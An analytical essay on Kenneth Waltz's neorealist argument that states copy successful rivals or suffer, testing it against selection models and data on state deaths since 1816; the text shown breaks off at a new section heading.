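# Do States That Fail to Copy Their Rivals Get Punished? The Neorealist Argument, Its Evidence and Advanced AI

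## What Waltz argued: states copy successful rivals or suffer for it

Neorealism, also called structural realism, is a theory of international politics that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It explains states' behavior by the situation they share, in which no authority stands above them and some hold far more power than others, rather than by their ideology or form of government. Waltz argued that competing states copy what has worked for their most successful rivals, and that those that fail to do so suffer for it. If he was right, a government that rejects a powerful technology its rivals adopt should expect to suffer as a result. This would apply to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems able to do much skilled civilian and military work.

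Neorealism is better known for predicting balancing, in which states arm themselves or band together against a state that grows too strong. Imitation takes up only a few pages of Waltz's book. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, called it a neglected area of neorealism and built a theory of military copying to fill the gap. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, ranks imitation equally with balancing and argues that the international system compels states to do both or risk elimination. Waltz's own wording was milder, and the two versions need different evidence to support them.

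### Anarchy and self-help

Waltz starts from anarchy, by which he means that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. A government whose neighbor invades can ask its friends for help, but there is no equivalent of a police force with the duty and the means to step in. Each state therefore has to see to its own safety, a condition Waltz called self-help. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces the theory's premises to two: states are the main actors and live under anarchy, and their first goal is to survive.

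Waltz left regimes out of his theory because very different states do very similar things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* mention two of the surprises that interested him, the alliance between France and Russia and the heavy military spending of the United States after the Second World War. A cause that varies from state to state cannot by itself explain what the states have in common, so Waltz looked for one that they share. Internal politics still affect what any single government does, which he never denied. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) wrote that a theory of international politics explains why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences, whereas a theory of foreign policy would explain why they behave differently.

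In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that each state must still secure itself even when new technology changes how some states do so. He called nuclear weapons the greatest change of their kind in modern history, perhaps in all of history, but still counted them as a change within the system.

### Socialization and competition

On pages 73 to 77 of the 1979 book, Waltz explained how an arrangement of states can affect their conduct even though it cannot give orders or levy fines. He argued that it does so through socialization and competition.

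For socialization his model is the group. Members praise conduct that fits the group's habits and ridicule conduct that does not, and a member who keeps offending either comes round or leaves. Those who remain then act more alike than before. Their characters need not have changed; members of a society, Waltz observed, differ from one another more than their visible behavior would suggest. Among states, socialization is the process by which dealing with others brings a government into line with common practice. (Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want in the first place, explain the same process differently.)

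The model for competition is the market, illustrated by shoe stores. Suppose a city's shoe stores are mostly near their customers. The owners may have studied the map, but the same pattern would appear if they had picked their sites on a whim, because stores in bad places would lose money and close, leaving the ones in good places. This is an example of selection, in which a population changes because some kinds survive or grow more than others, whether or not anyone intends or understands it.

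Waltz's reasoning came from economics. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) traces it to Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, who wrote around 1950, when evidence was growing that real firms do not calculate how to maximize profit. They answered that firms need not calculate, because those that happen to act profitably survive in the market. Enke compared successful entrepreneurs to houseflies that survive a cold night because they are inside a warm house, while equally clever flies die outside. Rendall notes that Waltz cited none of the three, but he adopted their argument and so did not have to assume that statesmen are rational. In his account, a state can succeed through intelligence or dumb luck, and its competitors then either copy it or "fall by the wayside."

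Commentators have often compared Waltz's states to the frightened individuals in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, who have no sovereign over them. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, argues that comparing states to firms is a better way to understand Waltz's book. The choice of comparison matters for imitation. Hobbes's individuals help explain why anarchy is dangerous, but firms also reorganize themselves under pressure, and Tong thinks the comparison with firms explains more fully how the system changes the attributes of states.

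The market story contains two mechanisms, selection and emulation. Selection requires nothing of the owners, because the bad stores close. Emulation, the deliberate copying of a rival's practice, requires someone to notice that the rival is doing well, work out which of its practices is responsible, and be able to reproduce it. Waltz combined the two under the heading of competition. Later writers have sorted them differently. Rendall uses competition for the weeding out of the unfit and socialization for imitation, while the think tank Defense Priorities, in a restatement written about the war in Ukraine, treats both socialization and emulation as products of competition. The mechanisms matter more than the labels. A set of states that have all copied the leader can end up looking much like a set from which the non-copiers have vanished.

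The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that states very rarely go out of existence, so the removal of failed states cannot explain much. But if failure is seldom fatal, governments need another reason to copy. Either copying is necessary for survival after all, or the theory needs an assumption about what motivates political leaders, which Waltz had hoped to avoid. Waltz wrote in 1979 that states that look after themselves less well than others will fail to prosper and will lay themselves open to danger, and that fear of this prompts the rest. That is plausible, but fear requires people who foresee consequences, so emulation brings back some of the calculation by leaders that Waltz had been able to leave out when he relied on selection.

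The pressure such a market puts on firms depends on how many of them there are. Waltz wrote in 1996 that in a perfectly competitive economy, every other maker soon copies a better mousetrap, and an economist can predict behavior precisely. In an oligopoly, where a few large firms dominate, the market constrains each firm but leaves it room to maneuver and even to manipulate the market, so economists can't predict with certainty what any one firm will do. Waltz thought international politics was more like an oligopoly. The strong version of the argument, that states must copy their rivals or risk elimination, therefore relies on a kind of market that Waltz himself thought was the wrong model. Rendall reports that when critics pointed out how few states die, Waltz replied in 1986 that oligopolistic firms seldom go bankrupt either, but their fortunes still rise and fall.

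### Prussian staff officers and Bolshevik diplomats

Waltz knew that anyone who looks hard enough can find examples that fit a theory, so he wanted cases that looked unlikely to fit. On pages 127 and 128 he offered two pieces of evidence, one for competition and one for socialization.

Prussia surprised most observers by defeating Austria in 1866 and France in the war that began in 1870. Part of its advantage came from its general staff, a standing body of trained officers who planned mobilization and campaigns in peacetime. The major continental powers and Japan quickly copied the system. Waltz argued that military competition produces this kind of imitation, so that rivals come to resemble one another in their weapons and even their strategies. He also cited Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who won the case for a German battleship fleet around 1900 by arguing that Germany could challenge Britain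 at sea only with ships and a doctrine like Britain's.

The harder case is the Bolsheviks, who came to power in 1917 preaching world revolution and despising diplomacy. Asked what he would do as foreign minister, Leon Trotsky said he would issue some proclamations and then close the ministry. But in 1922 Lenin sent Georgy Chicherin, who dressed and behaved like a traditional diplomat, to an international conference at Genoa and advised him to avoid big words. Chicherin reached an agreement with Germany, a fellow outcast but an ideological enemy. Waltz chose the example because the regime's beliefs were so opposed to conventional diplomacy. He thought it conformed anyway because a state competing with others may need their help and risks destruction if it refuses to act as they do.

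The Soviet example is a good choice, but it has limits. The Soviet government changed its diplomacy but kept one-party rule and its hostility to capitalism, so the case supports the claim that states come to behave more alike, which is much weaker than the claim that they become more alike. Neither example shows a state refusing to copy and then suffering for it. Austria and France copied after losing their wars, and the Bolsheviks adjusted before any rival had destroyed them. Both cases are evidence that states copy, but Waltz left his readers to make the reasonable inference that these states would have suffered badly if they had refused.

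### Who can afford not to copy

Britain and the United States did not follow the Prussian pattern. Waltz attributed this to their position outside the immediate arena of competition, and he qualified his whole argument accordingly, saying that nonconformist states come into line faster the more they are involved in the system. A convenient name for this involvement is exposure, meaning how far a state's safety depends on what its rivals do, given its geography, allies and enemies. France after 1870, with a united Germany on its border, was highly exposed. The United States, with an ocean on either side, could ignore a European military innovation for a long time.

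Allies can also lower the pressure to copy. Mearsheimer explains that in Waltz's theory a threatened state can balance by building up its own capabilities or by joining a coalition. Only the first gives it much reason to copy a rival's methods. Great strength may also exempt a state from the pressure. By 2000 Waltz was writing that a state stronger than any other can decide for itself whether to conform to structural pressures, with little to fear in the short run. He wrote there that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do.

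Waltz's argument needs this condition, but the condition can easily make the theory impossible to test. In the 1979 text, Waltz writes that the failure of Britain and the United States to copy "simply indicated" that they were outside the arena. This infers a state's exposure from the behavior that exposure should explain, so no state that failed to copy could ever count as evidence against the theory. The solution is to judge exposure separately, before looking at which states copied. This is easy for Britain and the United States in 1870, because the Channel and the Atlantic separated them from their rivals, but many other cases are less clear.

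On pages 124 and 125, Waltz asked what states will imitate, how quickly and how closely, and admitted that his theory gives no precise answers. He did not expect competitors to become identical. He also saw that a defender of the theory can too easily explain away a state's failure to follow successful practice by pointing to domestic causes that the theory leaves out. Taliaferro starts from this gap. He observes that states often copy late and unevenly, and he explains the lag with a model that includes a domestic factor, the state's power to extract resources. He also argues that an outside threat may push a state to counter a rival's practice with an innovation of its own.

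Mearsheimer sees a more fundamental problem. Waltz expects great powers to act foolishly quite often, because interest groups or ill-advised leaders override strategy, and he relies on the international system to punish them. His theory therefore allows for reckless states and, by the same logic, for states that refuse to copy their rivals. But international outcomes result largely from the actions of great powers, and Mearsheimer doubts that anyone can predict the outcomes without predicting those actions. Waltz had already conceded part of this in 1996, when he wrote that his kind of theory can explain a state's behavior only when outside pressure dominates its internal disposition, "which seldom happens."

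After these concessions, Waltz's remaining claim is that states that fail to copy successful rivals fare worse on average. One government's refusal to copy would not refute this, but a long record of highly exposed states refusing to copy and faring no worse than others would be a serious problem for it.

### Four claims inside one

"Copy or suffer" packs together several claims, and support for one of them is easy to mistake for support for the rest.

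- States copy the successful practices of their rivals, and copy sooner the more exposed they are.
- States that do not copy lose something by it: influence, territory, wars. Punishment, in what follows, means any such loss. Nobody has to intend it as a penalty.
- States that do not copy disappear. State death, the formal loss of independence through conquest, annexation, merger or break-up, is the extreme case of punishment.
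- States therefore grow alike.

Any of these can be true without the others. Rendall points out that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition but survived, while stronger states collapsed. States also die for reasons that have little to do with what they failed to copy. Germany overran Belgium and Norway in 1940 but left Switzerland and Sweden alone, and the legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, doubts that the two survivors had conducted their foreign policies with so much more skill. Governments may copy for prestige when they face no threat. States can come to resemble each other through copying alone, or simply because the ones that differ die out. They may not come to resemble each other at all if threatened states respond to a rival's strength with something new.

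Differences in exposure also make it hard to test copying and loss together. If every state in real danger copies, the holdouts will mostly be states that could safely refuse, as Britain could in the 1870s, and they will look unharmed. Their experience is little evidence of how much a state with a stronger rival on its border would suffer if it refused.

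## Models of selection: when competition alone could remove states that do not copy

Waltz's comparison of states with shoe stores relies on shoe stores closing often, but states almost never die. On pages 137 and 138 of his 1979 book, Waltz called their death rate "remarkably low", and he could name only four that had died against their will in the previous fifty years. Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, later used the same fact to argue against neorealism.

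How much the disappearance of badly run states can change the mix of states that remain depends on three conditions. First, states must differ in lasting ways, since competition cannot favor a type that governments adopt one year and drop the next. Second, those differences must affect which states survive. If a state falls because it lies on an invasion route, its fall does not favor one kind of army over another. Third, the circumstances that reward a practice must last longer than selection takes to work, or the practice will be out of date before the states without it have disappeared.

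Emulation interferes with selection, because a state that copies its rivals in time changes type before competition can remove it.

### Death rates and switching rates

Suppose that half of all states have copied a rival's practice and half have not. Each year 0.5% of the copiers and 1.5% of the non-copiers disappear. After a century about 61% of the copiers and 22% of the non-copiers remain, so non-copiers make up 27% of the survivors. This large shift requires nearly three fifths of the original states to disappear. Now suppose instead that no state disappears, but 3% of the remaining non-copiers adopt the practice each year. After a century non-copiers make up about 2.4% of all states.

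In the version with deaths, the ratio of non-copiers to copiers after *t* years is the starting ratio multiplied by

[(1 − non-copiers' death rate) / (1 − copiers' death rate)]^*t*

so what matters is the gap between the two rates. A gap of one percentage point halves the ratio about every 69 years.

Waltz's own figure gives a much smaller gap. The number of states grew a lot over his fifty years, but a hundred is a reasonable average, so four deaths in that time comes to 0.08% per state per year. The table applies that rate in two ways. The first keeps non-copiers at three times the risk of copiers. The second assumes that every state that died was a non-copier, which favors the selection argument as much as possible.

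| What happens each year | Non-copiers' share after 100 years (from 50%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% of copiers and 1.5% of non-copiers disappear | 27% |
| No state disappears; 3% of non-copiers switch | 2.4% |
| Waltz's death rate, split 0.04% and 0.12% | 48% |
| Waltz's death rate, split 0% and 0.16% | 46% |

At these rates, selection would take more than six hundred years to reduce non-copiers to 27% in the generous case and more than twelve hundred years in the other, which is longer than any military practice has stayed decisive.

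A defender of selection has two decent replies. First, fifty years is a short period, and counts over longer periods find more state deaths. Second, the average death rate may include many states that were never in serious danger. If only twenty of the hundred states were ever in such danger and all four deaths occurred among them, their death rate was 0.4% a year. If all four were also non-copiers, then at that rate non-copiers would fall to about 31% of that group in a century. So selection could matter among endangered states even if it hardly affects the world as a whole. But four deaths are too few to settle the matter. If half of states were non-copiers and copying made no difference to survival, there would still be a 31% chance that at least three of the four states that died were non-copiers.

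### Luck and changing conditions

Alchian, one of the economists whose argument Waltz adopted, had already worked out how much selection can achieve when nobody knows what they are doing. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be without knowing anything about the drivers. The drivers still moving will look as if they had planned well. If the gasoline supplies then move to another road, some of the stranded drivers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

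To survive, a firm needs only positive profits, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors, however poor they are. Similarly, ignoring a new weapon does a state no harm until some rival adopts it and learns to use it. Selection can also change a population while its members stay the same. In Alchian's example, wages rise and no firm adjusts its workforce. The average firm still comes to use less labor, because firms that rely heavily on it have higher costs and fail more often. Historians can therefore distinguish emulation from selection by checking whether individual governments changed their practice, which emulation requires and selection does not. A statesman's claim that he never considered his rivals is not evidence against selection.

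Luck makes survival hard to interpret. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met one of the remaining winners might credit him with great skill. Alchian concluded that a firm's hundred years in business are no evidence of its quality unless one knows how many firms started and what risks they ran. The same caution applies to the great powers, which are few and which historians tend to study because they lasted.

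Alchian expected firms to imitate because they are uncertain. They look for what successful firms have in common and copy it, whether or not it caused the success, and some that copy badly stumble on something better. Learning by trial and error is hard. Alchian compared the learner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can get any higher. In Alchian's words, "trial and error becomes survival or death" if the environment is also changing, because nobody can compare the result of one attempt with the result of another.

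Selection needs stable conditions, which is a serious problem in the case of states. In the first row of the table, which assumes very high death rates, non-copiers fall from 50% to about 38% in fifty years. If a new technology then reverses the advantage, the next fifty years bring them back to 50%, where they were a century earlier. Alchian's analysis may owe something to military problems of this kind. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of his early career, traces his concern with uncertainty to his work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US armed forces.

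### When war rewards states that can pay

Selection can change the size of states as well as their number, because a state can lose a lot of territory and still survive. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, estimate that the 42 main European peace settlements between 1500 and 1780 transferred 20.6 million square kilometers, including colonies, or 14% of the earth's land surface. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the taxes collected there. If the better-organized states keep winning land, more people will live under their practices, even if every losing state survives on a smaller territory.

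Gennaioli and Voth built a model to explain why some European states, after 1500, developed the ability to tax and others did not. Two rulers each decide how far to centralize tax collection, which means crushing or buying off the local nobles who have been keeping the money. Raising revenue *R* costs a ruler *cR*², because he starts with the districts that resist least, and *c* is higher in a divided country. War comes with probability θ. It uses up both rulers' revenue while it lasts, and afterward the winner collects the taxes of both countries. If the armies are equally large, the home ruler wins with probability

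*R*(home)^λ / [*R*(home)^λ + *R*(foreign)^λ]

where λ measures how much money counts in war. A ruler with twice his enemy's revenue wins 59% of the time if λ is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 89% if it is 3.

When the two countries are alike, each ruler settles on revenue of

*R* = (1/*c*) × [1 + θ(λ − 3)/4]

In guaranteed peace θ is zero and revenue is 1/*c*. If war is certain and λ is 1, revenue is half that. This contradicts the familiar idea that war makes states strong. The threat of war gives a ruler a reason to raise taxes, since money helps him win. But the war will consume much of what he raises, and if he loses, the enemy takes over the tax system he paid to build. When money has little effect on who wins, these two deterrents outweigh the incentive. In the formula, the threat of war increases revenue only when λ is above 3, but Gennaioli and Voth's proof that an equilibrium exists covers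 only values up to 1. To study wars in which money is decisive, they replaced the win probability with a simpler linear version.

In those wars, the ruler of the cohesive country builds up his tax system, partly to conquer his neighbor. The ruler of the divided country sees that centralizing would be too hard and that he would probably lose anyway, so he gives up. Waltz expected states to conform faster the more exposed they are, but in this model a state can be highly exposed, understand what its rival is doing and still decide that copying isn't worth it.

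The European record fits this pattern quite well. Using data on 374 battles, Gennaioli and Voth found that money became more important to victory as gunpowder, expensive fortifications and standing armies spread. As competition intensified, they found, weaker states fell further behind, and some reduced their tax effort. Tax per head, measured against local urban wages, rose tenfold in England between 1500 and the 1780s, from 1.5 to 15.5, while in the Ottoman Empire it slipped from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth by 1780. Attempts at reform there failed because the assembly of nobles had to agree unanimously, and Poland's neighbors partitioned it out of existence.

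Poland is one of the best examples of selection in European history. But its internal divisions both blocked reform and weakened it in other ways, so its fate doesn't show what would have happened to a united country that chose not to copy. Its disappearance was also unusual. Gennaioli and Voth acknowledge in a note that few states vanished altogether, and they suggest reading θ as the share of the loser's revenue that the winner takes. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists further conditions for military rivalry to build states, including a fairly capable state to begin with and a population dense enough to make losing land worse than fighting for it.

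In *Military Competition and Size and Composition of Economy and Government*, Teng (2012) modelled a similar contest between two states and found that they devote the largest share of output to the military when they are equally strong. If warfare changes so that the larger force has a greater advantage, evenly matched rivals spend more on their militaries, while badly mismatched ones spend less because the stronger side is very likely to win anyway. On this reasoning, a government faces the most pressure to keep up with a rival of similar strength.

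### What conflict favors over centuries

Even if conflict selects among states, it need not favor the ones that copy the leader. *Anti-Malthus* (Levine and Modica 2013) models a world of identical plots of land, each with its own society. People on a plot soon settle into a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no one can do better by changing only their own behavior. The plots affect one another only through conflict, which occasionally throws one of them into disorder. Which plots disrupt which depends on strength, which the model represents as a single number. A tiny group of invaders has a negligible chance of dislodging an established society, but the chance becomes appreciable once the invaders hold a comparable amount of land.

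Levine and Modica show that over the long run one kind of society will hold the land most of the time. This is the strongest of the societies that try to expand and whose members have reason to keep their society's arrangements going. Strength comes from what they call free resources, the output left after people have been fed and given enough reason to work, and after elites have taken their share. A crowded society of subsistence farmers has nothing left for war, while a tiny society has too little in total even if it is rich per person. Conflict therefore favors a population size between these extremes, and it does not reliably favor the most efficient economy.

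This supports Waltz in that competition wears down the weak even if nobody understands why. But his sensible state protects its own position and avoids conquest, and in this model such a state would gradually lose its territory because it would not fight to recover land that invaders had taken. The result also doesn't establish how long selection takes. Levine and Modica derive it for the case in which the chance of an upset against an established society approaches zero, and the strongest society takes longer to prevail as upsets become rarer.

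This kind of selection also does not necessarily preserve a balance of power. Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, found that when outsiders have little influence, conflict tends toward hegemony, with one state dominating the rest. In their example, the winner taxes too heavily, pays its officials too well and leaves its people worse off than they could be, so a state can evidently outlast its rivals without having practices that anyone would want to copy.

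In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*, Peter Turchin and colleagues (2013) simulated the rise of large states across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They assumed that war between societies spreads the costly institutions that hold large populations together, and that war became more intense as military technologies such as chariots and cavalry spread. The model accounted for 65% of the historical variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16% when they left out the spread of military technology. The full model's fit is impressive for so simple a model, and it depends heavily on military technology spreading between societies. But the simulation covers three thousand years, and a good match with the historical map does not show whether any particular society took up new institutions because it was conquered or because it expected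 to be. Turchin has also argued elsewhere that war is the main driver of large states (*Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*).

In another simulation, *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution*, small groups can merge into larger ones, and a group's chance of winning a war rises in proportion to its size. The merged groups soon dominate, mostly by outnumbering the others. Yet very small and very large groups coexist for hundreds of years, with fewer in between. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that, historically, societies have grown more complex more often than they have grown simpler, but also that many shrank because they failed to develop institutions suited to a larger territory or to new conditions.

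The speed of selection has also been a problem for anthropologists. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, collected records of small societies in New Guinea, where fighting was common and groups often broke up. Between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared in each generation. From these rates they estimated that a single advantageous custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through selection among groups. If a generation is 25 years, roughly 0.08% to 1.5% of groups disappeared each year, and Waltz's death rate for modern states is at the very bottom of that range.

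### Who does the punishing?

Customers punish a bad firm by shopping elsewhere, but a badly run state suffers only if other governments attack it, outmaneuver it or refuse to help it. Selection among states therefore depends on how competently other states act, and Waltz acknowledged that they often act foolishly.

Mearsheimer argues that this makes punishment unreliable. The other great powers failed to stop Prussia between 1864 and 1871, when it won three wars, and Germany in the 1930s. He thinks Hitler nearly knocked the Soviet Union out of the war in 1941, which would have left Germany dominant in Europe. He also cites Stephen Van Evera's list of states that achieved hegemony because no effective coalition formed against them: Rome, the Ch'in dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the western hemisphere. Mearsheimer is writing about reckless aggression, but his reasoning also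 applies to neglect. A government that lets its army fall behind may go unpunished for decades if its neighbors are timid, distracted or just as backward.

Foolish governments also make the world more dangerous for everyone else. If all states were as prudent as Waltz advised, Mearsheimer writes, there would be little great-power conflict, and so little to punish a state for failing to copy. But when some rivals may be reckless, a prudent state can't count on deterring them or on its allies arriving in time. It has good reason to become much stronger than it would otherwise need to be, and perhaps to strike first. Mearsheimer thinks a preventive war against Germany in 1936 would have been better than what followed. If states are not always rational, then, punishment is less certain in any one case, but careful governments have more reason to fear it. Mearsheimer ends by suggesting that Waltz's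 theory is most useful as advice on how states should behave. Copying successful rivals may well be sound advice even if selection is too weak to make states follow it.

Whether governments would follow that advice depends on which dangers they respond to. Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), divides realists on this point. Neorealists, on his reading, assume that states prepare for the worst because war is always possible, it can be ruinous, and nobody can be sure of another government's intentions. The rival branch, which he calls postclassical realism, assumes that states respond to how probable an attack is. Both branches agree that states live under anarchy and look after themselves, so Brooks concludes that anarchy alone does not explain why states would constantly balance against one another. That explanation depends mostly on the assumption of worst-case thinking, which he traces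 to a view of people as highly fearful by nature.

On the generous version of Waltz's death rate, 0.16% a year, a non-copier has about an 8% chance of disappearing within fifty years. A government that plans for the worst case will make almost any sacrifice to copy, because it could lose everything. One that thinks in probabilities will weigh the 8%, along with the risk of lesser losses, against the sacrifices copying requires. It may reasonably decide to wait if its neighbors seem peaceful or the new practice is very expensive.

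Brooks describes a similar conflict between armies and economies. Military strength depends in the long run on a productive economy, but heavy spending on arms now can leave less to invest in it. He writes that neorealists expect a state to put immediate military security ahead of the economy whenever the two conflict, while postclassical realists expect it to accept some military risk if the economic gain is large enough. Governments have done both. North Korea long favored its army, as did the Soviet Union until the mid-1980s, while Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s gave more weight to their economies and accepted somewhat less military security in the short term.

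## Counts of state deaths since 1816

Waltz's count of four state deaths in fifty years is too small to show which kinds of state die. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal pointed out that scholars often assume survival is a state's main goal, yet nobody had systematically studied how often states fail to survive. In her data, states died far more often before 1945 than Waltz's count suggests, and very few have died violently since.

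### What counts as a state, and as a death

Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, so a state can die without its borders changing. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted to replace the two governments and claimed no land.

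Her 2004 article takes its list of states from the Correlates of War Project, a database widely used in political science. For the years before 1920, the list includes a country only if it had at least 500,000 people and hosted formal diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. The totals given here come secondhand from an anonymous set of study notes on the article, Knowt's *State Death in the International System*. Of 202 states, 50 died between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violently, through conquest or occupation. Most of the others joined larger states or broke up.

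These totals do not give a yearly rate, because many of the 202 states existed for only part of the period. But Fazal wrote in 2022 that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. If there were roughly 65 states at a time, about 0.5% of them died each year, six times the rate implied by Waltz's four deaths. At 0.5% a year, 48% of states would disappear in 130 years. This agrees well with Fazal's 2007 book *State Death*, which uses a somewhat longer list of states and finds that nearly half of those on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

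A death rate this high makes selection more plausible than Waltz's figure did. If half of all states had copied their rivals and only non-copiers died, non-copiers would fall from 50% to about 27% of states in a century. But the assumption that only non-copiers died is the one most favorable to selection, and Fazal's data contain no evidence for it.

About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later regained statehood. According to Fazal, nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of which ones did.

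### Buffer states

Fazal's main finding is that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are much more likely to die than other states. Even if both rivals would rather leave the buffer independent than fight over it, each has to consider that the other might seize it and gain its resources and a better position for attack. Either could promise to stay out, but nobody could enforce the promise. Each therefore has a reason to seize the buffer first or agree to partition it. A weak state with only one strong neighbor is safer, because that neighbor is not competing with a rival to take it.

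According to the study notes, Fazal identified buffers by taking an existing list of long-running rivalries and drawing lines on a map between the outer borders of each pair. Any state inside the enclosed area counted as a buffer, unless an ocean separated the rivals. She then estimated the risk of death with a Cox proportional hazards model, which multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each characteristic of a state:

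risk of death = baseline risk × e^(*b*₁ × buffer + *b*₂ × after 1945 + *b*₃ × power + *b*₄ × alliance)

"Buffer" is 1 for buffer states and 0 for others, so e^*b*₁ is the ratio of a buffer state's risk to that of an otherwise similar state. This ratio is about 2.4 for violent deaths, according to Knowt, and about 3.1 for deaths of all kinds. The risk of violent death was 94% lower after 1945 than before (a ratio of 0.06). Neither power nor alliances made a detectable difference to that risk. The main results held when Fazal left out the deaths of the Second World War or added the Soviet Union's satellites.

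The result for power and alliances is a problem for neorealists, who expect both to protect a state. The alliance result is weaker evidence against them than the power result, because states in danger look for allies. Allied states may therefore have started out at greater risk, which would hide any protection the alliance gave them. With only 35 violent deaths, the model could also fail to detect a moderate effect of either power or alliances.

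Poland shows how hard it is to tell whether a state died because of its location or because it failed to copy its rivals. Gennaioli and Voth treat Poland as a country too divided to build a modern tax system, while Fazal treats it as a buffer whose three neighbors each feared the others' gains. Both descriptions are accurate. In 1791 Poland adopted a constitution that abolished the nobles' veto. Russia invaded the following year, and the second partition came in 1793. The reform didn't save Poland and may have hastened the attack, since a stronger Poland would have been harder to divide later.

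Fazal also applies her argument to the Dominican Republic, although she did not code it as a buffer. The United States occupied the country in 1916 partly out of fear that Germany would gain a foothold in the Caribbean. The case reasonably illustrates rivals trying to forestall each other, but it stretches the idea, because a great power can imagine a rival gaining a foothold in almost any small country nearby.

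Other researchers have questioned whether location itself is the cause. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death, so buffers may die because others claim more of their land. Douglas Lemke tested this explanation in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book on state death. He found strong support for the claim that being a buffer is dangerous, and none for the territorial dispute argument. Buffers were also more likely to lose wars, which accounts for some of their deaths.

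Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) is a useful test because it covers many more cases, including "territorial contenders," which control land and people but lack diplomatic recognition. Lemke still found no relationship between a state's strength and its death, and states that won conflicts did not survive longer. But his definition of death is broad. Gleditsch notes in a review that it includes cases in which a contender replaces the government, which many people would call a revolution.

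### The states the older list left out

Requiring states to have British and French diplomatic missions excluded most of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century. To correct this for her 2007 book, Fazal searched British and French archives and added countries that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with either power, as she explains in *State Membership in the International System*.

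Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher went further and dropped the European test. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (2013), they identified 363 states, 100 of them new to such lists. The number of states fell steeply from 134 in 1816 to a low in 1912, then grew rapidly after 1945. The second version of the dataset, described in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020), lowered the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000 and includes 482 states.

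| List | Minimum population | States since 1816 | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, as used by Fazal in 2004 | 500,000 | 202 | 50 |
| International System(s) Dataset, version 1 | 100,000 | 363 | about 170 |
| International System(s) Dataset, version 2 | 10,000 | 482 | about 285 |

The last two figures are estimates made by subtracting the roughly 195 existing states from the total. With these estimates, the share of states that have ended rises from a quarter to nearly three fifths.

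The second version added 120 states, all of which had ended by 1944. By the codebook's dates, 56 of them ended between 1880 and 1914, when European powers were dividing up Africa and completing their conquests in Asia. The 120 lasted about fifty years on average, counting from 1816 or from their founding if that was later, so around 2% of those still in existence ended each year. This rate overstates the danger to small states in general, because those that survived were already in the first version and so are not among the 120.

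Colonial conquest looks like better evidence for Waltz than anything on the older list, because the conquered states are the most likely to have died for lack of their rivals' methods. The Benin Empire, in what is now Nigeria, fell in 1897 to a British force with much better weapons, and many other African and Asian states faced armies they could not match. But many of these states had little time, money or access to suppliers, so lacking a weapon doesn't mean they chose not to copy it.

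Some of the 120 do not fit this description. Twelve were small German states that ended in 1866, the year Prussia defeated Austria. No army reform would have allowed Waldeck or Frankfurt to hold out against Prussia. In southern Africa, the Mthetwa and Ndwandwe kingdoms ended in 1817 and 1820 during wars with their African neighbors. Griffiths and Butcher found that South and Southeast Asia lost states steadily, while Africa gained new states as others died.

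Diplomatic standing mattered too. Fazal found that African and Asian countries with only commercial treaties were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East where the colonial powers had embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened missions there, a slight that she describes as often a prelude to invasion. By contrast, Goettlich (2025) shows in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that between 1815 and 1914 European states conquered no territory from each other's established colonies, even though they had often fought over colonies in the previous century. A small Portuguese colony and a neighbouring African kingdom might have been equally easy to overrun, but European states treated only the kingdom as open to conquest, which differences in weapons cannot explain.

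### Why conquest nearly stopped

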